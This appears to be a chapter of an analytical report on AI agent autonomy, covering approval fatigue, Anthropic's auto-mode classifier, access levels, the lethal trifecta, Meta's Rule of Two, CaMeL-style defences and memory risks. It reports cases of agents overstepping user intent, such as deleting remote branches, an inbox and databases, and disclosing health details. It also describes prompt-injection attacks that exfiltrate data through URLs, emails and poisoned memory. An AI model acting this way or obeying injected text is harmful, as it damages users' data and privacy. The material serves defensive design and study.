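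Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) addresses that question with two sets of records from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. The calls come from thousands of customers, but Anthropic couldn't link them into sessions. The second set contains complete interactive sessions, but only from Claude Code, Anthropic's own software agent, which people use overwhelmingly for programming. Claude classified the records, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data.

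At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Anthropic interprets this as trust growing gradually, but notes that some users may have just been changing a default they disliked. People who distrusted the tool had also probably stopped using it long before their 750th session, so the trend may partly reflect who kept using it.

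A turn is the work Claude Code does before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. It didn't jump when new models came out, but rose smoothly, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. This is only weak support for treating autonomy as separate from capability, because the length of a turn also depends on the size of the task and the speed of the software. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

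On the public API, Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. People were less involved in the work that is probably hardest to check. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Both percentages are upper bounds because, when researchers checked the classifications, they found that Claude had sometimes seen human involvement where there was none but had rarely missed it.

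Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But a job can include many calls, so its risk can be higher than that percentage suggests. If irreversible calls occurred at random, a job of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, but Anthropic couldn't tell how many jobs included one because it couldn't link calls from the same job.

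Claude also scored the risk and autonomy of the calls from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Monitoring email and alerting operators to urgent messages scored 7.5 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both. This is reassuring about typical use but less so about rare uses, because the analysis excluded groups with too few calls or customers. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so more groups may score high on both as more hospitals and banks adopt agents. However, Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

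Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Claude also took more actions per prompt when the user knew the subject well, about 12 for experts compared with five for novices.

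### Approval fatigue

Most permission prompts concern execution, which people largely leave to the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people asked too often stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the figure is 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A plan concerns what the user wants done, so a user can judge it without understanding every command.

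A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are inattentive. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Finding out what reviewers miss requires showing them commands known to be dangerous.

Anthropic did this through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers. They knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. At that rate, removing the reviewer from the earlier calculation would increase the expected harm by only about 16%.

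The testers did become less careful over time, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this decline, but not why testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands early on. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so people protecting their own files might block more.

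Frequent prompts can also lead users to remove the gate. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system). A stricter gate may protect these users less than one that interrupts them less often.

### Replacing the approver with a classifier

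In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a setting in which software makes many of the approval decisions. The setting began as a research preview and became generally available in July. Claude Code can read files and edit those in the user's project without review. A separate classifier model examines riskier actions, such as shell commands and tasks for subagents. OpenAI took a similar step with Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that decides, in place of the user, whether Codex may act beyond its sandbox.

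Anthropic designed the classifier mainly to stop an agent from going further than its user intended. In one incident from the company's internal log, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program's code). Claude listed the branches on a remote server and issued a command to delete them, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. The classifier compares the agent's tool calls with the user's messages. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification can't influence it.

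The classifier uses a fast filter to flag any doubtful action, then a slower check to reason about it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the harmless calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching ones. Adding the slower check made auto mode much less disruptive, reducing blocked harmless calls to 0.4%, but raised the share of overreaching calls missed to 17%.

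Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine cases, which is too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. That interval accounts only for chance, and the sample has other limits. The cases all came from Anthropic's own employees, and only from sessions in which the employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, which may therefore perform worse on new ones.

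The classifier's value depends on what it replaces. Without any checks, all 52 actions would have run. The classifier stopped about 43 of them, which is a large improvement even if its true miss rate is 30%. For a user who carefully reviews each command, switching to the classifier is a loss if that user would have caught more than 83% of these actions. Anthropic makes both comparisons and advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes infrastructure. The small sample matters mainly for the comparison with careful reviewers, because 52 actions are too few to tell whether a reviewer who catches 80% of overreaching actions is better or worse than the classifier.

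Many users probably fall between these extremes. In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Auto mode is a clear improvement for someone who reviews commands as those testers did. But these commands were plainly dangerous, and the classifier may perform worse when an agent goes slightly beyond what its user wanted.

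Records of real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic also published these comparisons in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so independent tests are especially useful. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that six existing approval systems, including auto mode with a different classifier model, let harm through in 14.8% to 21.2% of tasks.

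### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic says people can supervise an agent without approving each action, because they can watch it and interrupt when something goes wrong. In its February study, users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users also approved more actions automatically. Anthropic concludes that they were actively monitoring the work, and argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action.

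This is a reasonable account of how experienced programmers work. A programmer who has to approve 50 routine file edits may have less attention left for the one that matters. But interruption only protects a user who is watching. If the user is asleep, an agent that needs approval leaves an email as a draft, while one that relies on interruption sends it. Interruption also has to work quickly and from wherever the user is. Summer Yue tried remotely to stop her agent from deleting her inbox and failed.

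The rise in interruptions is also hard to interpret. Anthropic classified only 32% of them as supplying missing context or corrections, and another 17% as responses to Claude being slow, hanging or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which require more human input regardless of how closely they are watching.

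Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead, because an experienced user's turns may contain more actions. Suppose new users' turns contain five actions and experienced users' turns contain 12, the averages that Anthropic found for novices and experts. Interruptions would then fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even though they rise from 5% to 9% of turns. This is only an illustration, because "novice" and "expert" here describe how well people know a subject, rather than how long they have used Claude Code. But it shows that people could interrupt more turns while supervising each action less.

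More importantly, these figures don't measure whether the interruptions prevented any harm, or whether users who approve everything automatically are watching at all. Researchers could test this with an experiment like the one with the paid testers, by planting a simulated dangerous action in an automatically approved run and counting how many users stop it in time. Anthropic's February study has no such test, so it can't show that users who can interrupt stop a larger share of dangerous commands than the 13.6% that the testers refused.

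An agent can also limit its own autonomy by stopping to ask questions. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic considers this a useful form of oversight but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code now starts interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default on every plan. The mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, and Anthropic warns that it does not guarantee safety. In the February study, users typically approved more actions automatically only after gaining experience, and they had also learned to interrupt more often. Software now handles most approvals for new users from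 the start, before they have had a chance to learn when to step in.

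## Source access: what the assistant may read, and what it may then change

When software approves most of an assistant's actions, the damage from a wrong approval depends on what the assistant can reach. Deployers limit that reach through source access and action rights. Safin and Balta combine the two in a five-level ladder, with each level including the abilities of those below it. The table applies their ladder to the overnight mail assistant.

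| Level | What the assistant can reach | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supplied text only | Whatever the user puts in the conversation | Summarises a thread that the user pastes in |
| 2. Safe local tools | Checks and sandboxed code, with no link to outside systems | Finds two clashing dates in a pasted itinerary |
| 3. Read-only external sources | The web, document stores and databases, without changing them | Searches the mailbox and looks up train times |
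| 4. Reversible writes | Drafts, pending records and editable fields | Saves a draft reply |
| 5. Committed writes | Final submissions, official records and payments | Sends the reply and buys the ticket |

Levels 4 and 5 differ only in how hard it is to undo an action. That difficulty depends on how the tool works and what it takes to restore the earlier state, so a user's approval doesn't reduce it.

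A designer who wants reversible actions has to change the tool. In one method, which Safin and Balta call "write staging," the assistant writes to a provisional record and a separate step makes it official. The drafts folder in a mail program works like this. If a system has no equivalent, a developer can build a staging layer outside it, though this adds some delay.

One of Safin and Balta's examples shows that reversibility can be hard to judge. A public-sector organisation uses an agent to classify incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. They place these emails at level 4, partly because recipients can correct mistakes. This is reasonable if the only problem is that a document went to the wrong office, since the office can forward it. But if the document contains someone's medical history, forwarding it doesn't undo the disclosure. A designer therefore has to consider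 the routing error and the disclosure separately.

Safin and Balta also hold that a new tool or source adds agency only if it expands what the system can accomplish in its task. Suppose the assistant is arranging a lunch with a colleague and can already read the user's calendar. A second tool that displays the same calendar adds nothing, while access to the colleague's calendar lets it find a time without asking. Counting an assistant's tools is therefore a poor way to measure its agency.

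But this test is less useful for judging risk. A folder of tax returns doesn't help to arrange lunch, so by this definition it adds no agency, but it does give an attacker something to steal. Whether a source is redundant depends on the task, and an attacker's task differs from the user's.

### The lethal trifecta

For security, the kind of source an assistant can read matters more than the number. Private sources contain data that could be stolen, untrusted sources can contain an attacker's prompt injection, and a channel to the outside world lets the assistant send the data to the attacker. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns that an attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines all three.

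An assistant that can read ten private folders but no untrusted text won't encounter instructions from an attacker. If its user adds an eleventh folder, a theft would expose more data, but an attacker would still have no way to start one. If the user instead lets it read web pages, an attacker can put instructions in those pages, and the folders are protected only because the assistant has no way to send data out.

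Users can easily assemble the combination by accident. A tool that reads a mailbox provides both private data and untrusted text, since anyone can send the user an email. Willison describes a single connector for GitHub, a software hosting service, that had all three properties. It could read the user's private projects and public issue reports, which strangers can file. It could also propose changes to a project, and an attacker could use those proposals to extract the private data.

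The route by which data can leave is often the hardest part to recognise. Willison counts any web request as such a route, because the requested address can itself contain data. Suppose an injected instruction tells the assistant to load an image from an attacker's server and add the user's password-reset code to the end of the address. The server receives the code, even though the assistant appears only to have opened an image. A link containing the code can have the same effect if the user clicks it.

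This shows that the ladder is a better guide to what an assistant might damage than to what it might leak. A level 3 assistant can't modify any record, but if it can read private mail and request any web address, it has all the access an attacker needs to steal the mail.

Companies sell filters that try to detect injected instructions, and often claim they catch 95% of attacks. Willison considers this a failing grade in security, where an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who made 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Attackers can also learn from failed attempts. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attackers defeated a combination of two defences every time, and 12 others with similar ease. These defences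 made successful attacks less likely but couldn't guarantee to prevent them.

Vendors have fixed most of the reported cases, usually by blocking the route through which stolen data could be sent out. But when a user connects one company's mailbox tool to another company's web browser, neither company controls the combination. Willison advises such users to avoid combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

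### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

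An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously and needs, at minimum, supervision through an approval gate or another reliable check. Property C is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes any change of state, so the rule also applies to an injection that makes an agent delete files or spend money without stealing any data.

Meta illustrates the rule with a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot, which summarises new messages, searches the existing inbox and sends replies. An attacker sends it a spam email with hidden instructions to collect private messages from the inbox and forward them. Email-Bot has all three properties, so the attack works. Removing any one of them stops the attack, but the effect on the user depends greatly on which one is removed.

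Without A, Email-Bot processes messages only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, so the spam and its instructions never enter the context window. But the user loses help with every message from a new client or an unfamiliar company. The restriction also has to cover searches of the old inbox, because a stranger's message from last year can contain an injection too. Even then, an injection may arrive through a trusted friend who forwards a stranger's text or loses control of an account.

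Without B, Email-Bot has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta suggests running it in a test environment, where an injection would have no meaningful impact. This may be useful to a developer training the assistant, but it isn't much use to someone who wants help with their own mail.

Without C, Email-Bot can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The spam can still mislead the model, but the model can't send the inbox to the attacker. Email-Bot keeps its most useful functions, since it can still read everything and write replies. A developer can enforce the recipient limit with what Safin and Balta call tool fencing, in which the tool itself rejects any call outside set limits, such as a message to an unknown address.

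An agent can sometimes change its pair of properties during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that starts with A and C, researching on the open web, and gains access to internal systems only after its communication is permanently switched off. Communication must stay off because the web pages are still in the agent's context. A new session removes them, although untrusted text can return if the assistant saved it to memory.

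### Harm from the permitted pairs

Preventing Email-Bot's data theft doesn't make every pair of properties safe. An agent with A and C might read public comments and update a community website. It holds no private data, but a comment containing injected instructions could make it delete the events page or post a fraudulent link. The rule would cover this agent if the website counted as a sensitive system, because the agent would then have all three properties. But applying the rule this way would depend on the developer recognising in advance everything an attacker might want to damage.

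An agent that can access sensitive systems or private data, and can also change things or communicate externally, can do harm without any attacker. For example, a filter for untrusted senders would not have stopped Summer Yue's agent from deleting her emails. An agent that reads untrusted input and has access to private data, but cannot act, can still give its user a false summary. The user may then make a payment that the agent could not make itself.

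Meta acknowledges much of this. The rule aims to reduce the most severe consequences of prompt injection, and Meta says satisfying it does not protect against agents' mistakes, hallucinations or excessive privileges. Less serious effects of injection, such as misinformation in a response, may also remain. Even a compliant design can fail if a user blindly confirms a warning, so Meta presents the rule as a supplement to established security principles, such as giving software only the access it needs.

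Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses poorly, including background processes for which human approval is disruptive or ineffective. The overnight mail assistant is one of these. It can comply by leaving its replies as drafts until morning, but a user who wants it to answer urgent messages at 3 a.m. needs it to have all three properties while nobody is awake to supervise. Meta is researching whether software could supervise instead. That would bring back the problem with filters, because an overseer that is also a language model can miss an attack or be misled by one.

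### Disclosure without an attacker

Assistants can also reveal private information when nobody is trying to steal it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, cites incidents in which agents' mistakes deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. Personal assistants might more often make less dramatic mistakes. For example, a user asks her assistant to tell her manager that she can't attend Thursday's meeting, and the assistant finds a letter from a clinic and tells the manager that she is having a biopsy.

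The assistant had permission to read the letter and to write to the manager, and no stranger gave it instructions. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains what went wrong. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the kind of information and the terms of sharing. A clinic may tell a patient about her biopsy, and she may tell her sister, but neither disclosure makes it appropriate for her assistant to tell her employer.

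Source access directly increases this risk. An assistant that can read only the calendar might know that the user is busy on Thursday but not why. If it can also read the mailbox, it has to decide which facts belong in each message. The Rule of Two doesn't help much with this decision, because the manager would probably be on any list of trusted recipients.

Some security software can catch part of the problem by labelling data with the people allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues describe a scheme in which anything an agent derives from two documents may go only to people who can read both. If only the user can read the clinic's letter, but she and her manager can both read the meeting invitation, a message based on both documents may go only to her. A check before sending would stop the message about the biopsy.

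However, their agent also allows a message that fails this check if the decision to send it came only from trusted text. The user's own request is trusted, so the assistant could send the biopsy message even though the manager isn't a permitted reader of the letter. This exception makes sense in a defence against injection, because it lets users share their own data when they choose to. But it offers no protection when the user wants to send a message and the assistant includes a fact it should have left out.

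A list of readers also can't record the terms on which someone shared information. An employee might tell her manager about an illness to arrange time off, without expecting the same manager to include it in notes for her annual review. Kolluri and colleagues decided against letting users lower a document's confidentiality for all later uses, because whether a disclosure is appropriate often depends on the situation. They prefer to ask about each action. Users may be good at this kind of approval, since the employee doesn't need to understand code to notice the word "biopsy" in a draft.

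### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Many useful tasks require private data, untrusted text and outside communication together. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, tries to make such tasks safer by separating the model that plans actions from the one that reads untrusted text.

Suppose a user tells the assistant to send the meeting notes to the address in Bob's latest message. A planning model sees this request and descriptions of the available tools, but not Bob's message. It writes a short program that finds the message, has a second model extract the address, retrieves the notes and sends them. The second model is quarantined, so it can read the message but can't call any tools. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps the extracted address in a variable, which the planning model never reads.

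If the message also contains an instruction to forward the user's password-reset emails, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But it can only return a value, and the program has no line that forwards those emails. The attacker can't add one because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the attacker's text.

The attacker could still replace Bob's address with another. The program would then run as planned but send the notes to the wrong person. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, CaMeL deals with this by recording where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy and allows or denies the call. The policy could block the notes from being sent to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

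Even with these protections, untrusted text can affect which of the program's existing branches runs. If the user asks the assistant to pay any invoice marked as overdue and file the rest, a false "overdue" notice can trigger a payment. The quarantined model can also return a misleading summary, which the user may believe. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds that CaMeL's software can sometimes leave a variable labelled as trusted when an untrusted condition has determined its value.

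### The cost in completed tasks

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much the separation reduces task success. They tested five language models in systems where one agent assigns work to several others and each agent runs its own copy of CaMeL. On 112 professional tasks from a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the average reduction was 13.4 points.

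Most of the failures occurred because the planning model has to write its program before it sees any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds a reference to a second file can open that one too, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for it. The planning model also needs to know the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers had to add this information to the tool descriptions. In some runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar request instead, and the program continued as if it had the requested data.

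To measure the benefit, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. They ran 949 attacks against each model in each configuration. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. The success rate fell most for the older GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. The remaining successes all involved text passing from one agent to another, which is a coordination weakness.

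CaMeL's value to a deployer depends heavily on the model. On this benchmark, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so adding it would reduce the number of tasks completed with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because the benchmark may not include strong enough attacks. They note that attackers had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, which matters most when the attack is new.

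CaMeL may also reduce task completion more than the tests showed. The researchers tested it without any policies on who may receive which data, because the results would have depended on the policies they chose. An assistant that enforced such policies would probably block some harmless actions as well as harmful ones, and so complete fewer tasks.

Other designs let the planner read untrusted text but restrict what it can do afterwards. This avoids CaMeL's problem with unexpected data, but, as *Kairos* (2026) explains, every later action inherits the untrusted label, so the software may refuse even a step that the task requires, such as adding a summary of a downloaded paper to a local file. FIDES, a Microsoft design, lets the planner either leave the text hidden in a variable or read it and be restricted more tightly afterwards.

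According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of these kinds have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, but they argue that the comparison was unfair. Earlier tests counted a task as failed if the defence blocked a necessary action, but let the undefended agent act freely. In practice, many agents without such a defence ask a person to approve each consequential action. If the defence can prove that an action is safe from injection, nobody needs to check that action for injection.

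They therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking a person for anything. By this measure, the defences increase what an agent can do alone. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of the tasks, while FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, their extension of FIDES, completed 59.1% because it gives the planner the security policies, so the planner can look for a way to do each task that complies with them.

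The gain is smaller when people are available to approve actions. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% compared with 75.7%) but needed about half as many approvals (an average of 19.2 across its completed tasks, compared with 36.8).

Part of this reduction comes from letting a user endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. But an endorsement also removes the restrictions on everything in the email, including any hidden instruction the user missed, so one careless approval can let through ten actions instead of one. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would stop actions caused by an injection, so their results don't measure this risk.

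The type of task also makes a large difference. In a separate test, agents had to post a comment or upvote a post on simulated versions of Reddit and GitLab, another service for software projects. Injections diverted ordinary agents in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agents in every comparison. These tasks are close to an ideal case because the agent can comment or vote without reading any untrusted text. An assistant that has to act on the contents of an email can't avoid untrusted text so easily.

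### How many tools act as well as read

The UK AI Security Institute has published evidence on how far developers are moving from tools that read to tools that act. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Human experts agreed with 81% of these classifications.

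Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over the 16 months. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. (*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, gives the overall starting share as 24% in a chart caption.) Developers downloaded action tools disproportionately often. These tools made up only 36% of those published, so the increase isn't just a result of how many exist.

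Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Stein could match only 3,854 of the study's 19,388 software packages to download records, and those records don't show whether an agent used a tool after someone installed it. The records also leave out the ready-made connectors that people add to chatbots, so they represent software developers better than ordinary users. Packages mainly for software development and other computing work accounted for 90% of downloads.

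The method may also overstate how much agents act. A package can contain several tools, and Stein counted each installation as one use of every tool in it. Suppose a browser package has 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading pages. For each installation, 75% of the counted uses would be actions, even if the user only wanted an agent to look up articles. Browser and computer-control packages drove much of the increase, so part of it may reflect how developers divide these packages into tools.

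A rise in action tools also does not mean an equal rise in irreversible actions, because the category includes both editing a local file and transferring cryptocurrency, which are on different levels of the ladder. Irreversible calls were rare in Anthropic's sample, but tools for consequential actions are becoming more widely available. By Stein's count, the number of packages that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

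General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They are especially hard to place on the ladder because an assistant can use the same clicking tool to read a train timetable at level 3, save a draft at level 4 and buy a ticket at level 5. If the user is logged in to a mail account, the browser can also give the assistant private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out, all at once. A deployer can remove a payment tool or limit the accounts it can pay, but blocking clicks would disable the browser. Stein suggests that future systems could use the context of a general-purpose tool call to decide whether to allow it, and that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate large transfers.

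## Memory: what the assistant keeps between sessions

Memory determines what information an assistant keeps from one session to the next, while source access and action rights limit what it can read and do during a session. The overnight mail assistant saved a note that its user dislikes meetings before ten, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. But the assistant may still follow that note months later, after the reason for it has gone.

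### The memory cycle

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: writing, storing, retrieving, acting, sharing and forgetting. A memory might begin with the user telling the mail assistant, "No meetings before ten this month, please, while my daughter settles in at nursery."

In ChatGPT, the model saves memories itself by calling a tool. In Mem0, an open-source memory system, a separate model called a memory manager reads the exchange afterwards and picks out what to keep. Either model can save things nobody asked it to save.

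The software then condenses the entry and may merge it with others. It might store "Dislikes meetings before ten", which is short and easy to find but leaves out the time limit and the reason.

When a later session starts, the software chooses which entries to retrieve. Some systems load all of them. Others retrieve the few entries closest in meaning to the new request, or use another model to choose. The software then adds the chosen entries to the new context window. Unless the software has recorded where an entry came from, the model can't distinguish a note the user dictated from one based on a stranger's email.

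Deletion should end the cycle, but removing the visible entry may leave copies in summaries, search indexes and logs.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express the main steps in two equations:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

*U* is everything the assistant receives in one session, including documents, and *M* is its existing memory. The writing step, *W*, adds new entries to produce *M′*. In a later session with a new input, *U′*, the retrieval step, *R*, selects entries and the model, *G*, produces the response, *y*. Because *U* isn't in the second equation, it can affect the response only through the entries that *W* kept. The assistant can therefore act on a document that is no longer in its input.

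### Levels of memory

| Level | What carries over | What it adds | How far an error can spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No continuity; the user explains everything again | The current session |
| Task notes that expire | Progress on one job, until the job ends | A long job can continue in a new session | Later sessions of that job |
| Facts about one user | Preferences, contacts, past decisions | The user repeats less | Any later session for that user |
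| Stored experience | Records of how the assistant did earlier tasks | The assistant can reuse methods that worked | Any later task that looks similar |
| Shared store | Entries from several users or agents | Newcomers start with what others learned | People who never saw the source |

A deployer can grant each kind of memory separately. For example, the mail assistant could keep a list of the messages it has answered this week but no facts about its user. The distinction between facts and experience matters when a memory is wrong, because an incorrect fact about Bob affects tasks involving Bob, whereas an incorrect method for checking invoices can affect every invoice.

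Recall tests show the benefit of remembering a user most clearly. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave five memory systems an average of 48 past conversations, then a series of unrelated tasks, and finally a question about the conversations. Depending on the memory system, the assistants correctly answered 64% to 77% of these questions, which an assistant with no memory of the conversations would have had to guess.

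There is also evidence that shared memory helps. In *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), communities of up to 90 agents built shared stores of knowledge. On telecom tasks that were not used to build the stores, a new agent with access to a store did significantly better than one without. This is closer to the test that Lin and colleagues recommend, which compares an agent's work with and without its memory while keeping its tools the same.

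### When the cause is gone before the effect appears

If an assistant has no memory, a mistake or a hostile sentence usually stops affecting it when the session ends. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, while one that stores the claim as a preference might leak all the later ones too.

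The delay also makes the cause hard to find. If the assistant misdirects an invoice in June because of an email it read in March, the record of the June session may contain only an ordinary request and an ordinary-looking note. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that memory can become "silently authoritative" when the assistant treats something from a passing exchange as established knowledge. They add that existing research doesn't show how common such failures are in deployed systems.

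Tests that cover only one session can miss attacks that take effect later. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents remained vulnerable to planted content that took effect in a later interaction, even when they resisted most attacks within a single one.

### Failures without an attacker

The nursery note shows how a true statement can become outdated. The user asked for later meetings for a month, but the assistant recorded a permanent dislike of early ones. Searching by meaning doesn't solve this, because an outdated entry can match a request as closely as a current one. If memory contains both "Bob works in Leeds" and "Bob has moved to York", a question about Bob's office could retrieve either.

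Some outdated entries are worth keeping. Lin and colleagues point out that an auditor may need a former policy to review last year's decisions, although nobody should apply it today. The software therefore needs to record when each entry was valid as well as its content. The main benchmarks for memory security test planted entries, so they can't measure how often legitimate ones go out of date.

Entries can also drift from what the user said as software rewrites them. Lin and colleagues describe a test in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The claim sometimes appeared in the agent's notes with more confidence than the user had expressed. Editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less, so their wording was part of the reason for that reliance.

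Small losses of this kind add up. If a system rewrote its notes every week, and each rewrite had a 90% chance of keeping the word "probably", the word would survive ten weeks in only about 35% of the notes that started with it. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related problem it calls "memory laundering", in which a summary changes the form of contaminated content and carries it into later work. The paper argues for controls on what agents read and write, since a check on the final output comes after the summary has already influenced it.

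Users can unintentionally reinforce an error in the assistant's memory. In simulated conversations described by Lin and colleagues, agents repeated personal details from a stored profile or took them for granted, and the users' replies then reinforced the profile. For example, a mail assistant might conclude from one lunch that its user is vegetarian and suggest only vegetarian restaurants, and each booking would then look like further evidence. When researchers suppressed the agents' statements about personal attributes, this reinforcement weakened and the agents kept much of the improvement in their responses.

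An agent's behaviour can drift even if every record in its memory is accurate, so checking each record for errors would not catch the drift. The same survey describes controlled tests in which an agent's later behaviour depended on which experiences it kept and the order in which it condensed them.

An assistant can use an accurate memory in the wrong setting. *Are You Sure?* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that schedules a health appointment, then books a flight and enters the user's recent heart surgery in the "special requirements" field without the user's explicit consent. The researchers constructed this scenario, so it doesn't show how often assistants do this. In terms of contextual integrity, the agent took information the user had shared for medical care and gave it to an airline, which is a different setting. Persistent memory makes this harder to anticipate, because the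 appointment and the flight could be a year apart. But banning health details from travel bookings would be too strict, since a passenger recovering from surgery may want the airline to provide a wheelchair.

A memory store shared by several users adds the risk that one person's entries will reach another. Lin and colleagues describe tests with synthetic users in which a search over a pooled store returned another user's entries. The researchers could block this by separating the stores, searching only the requester's entries, or checking ownership before passing the results to the model.

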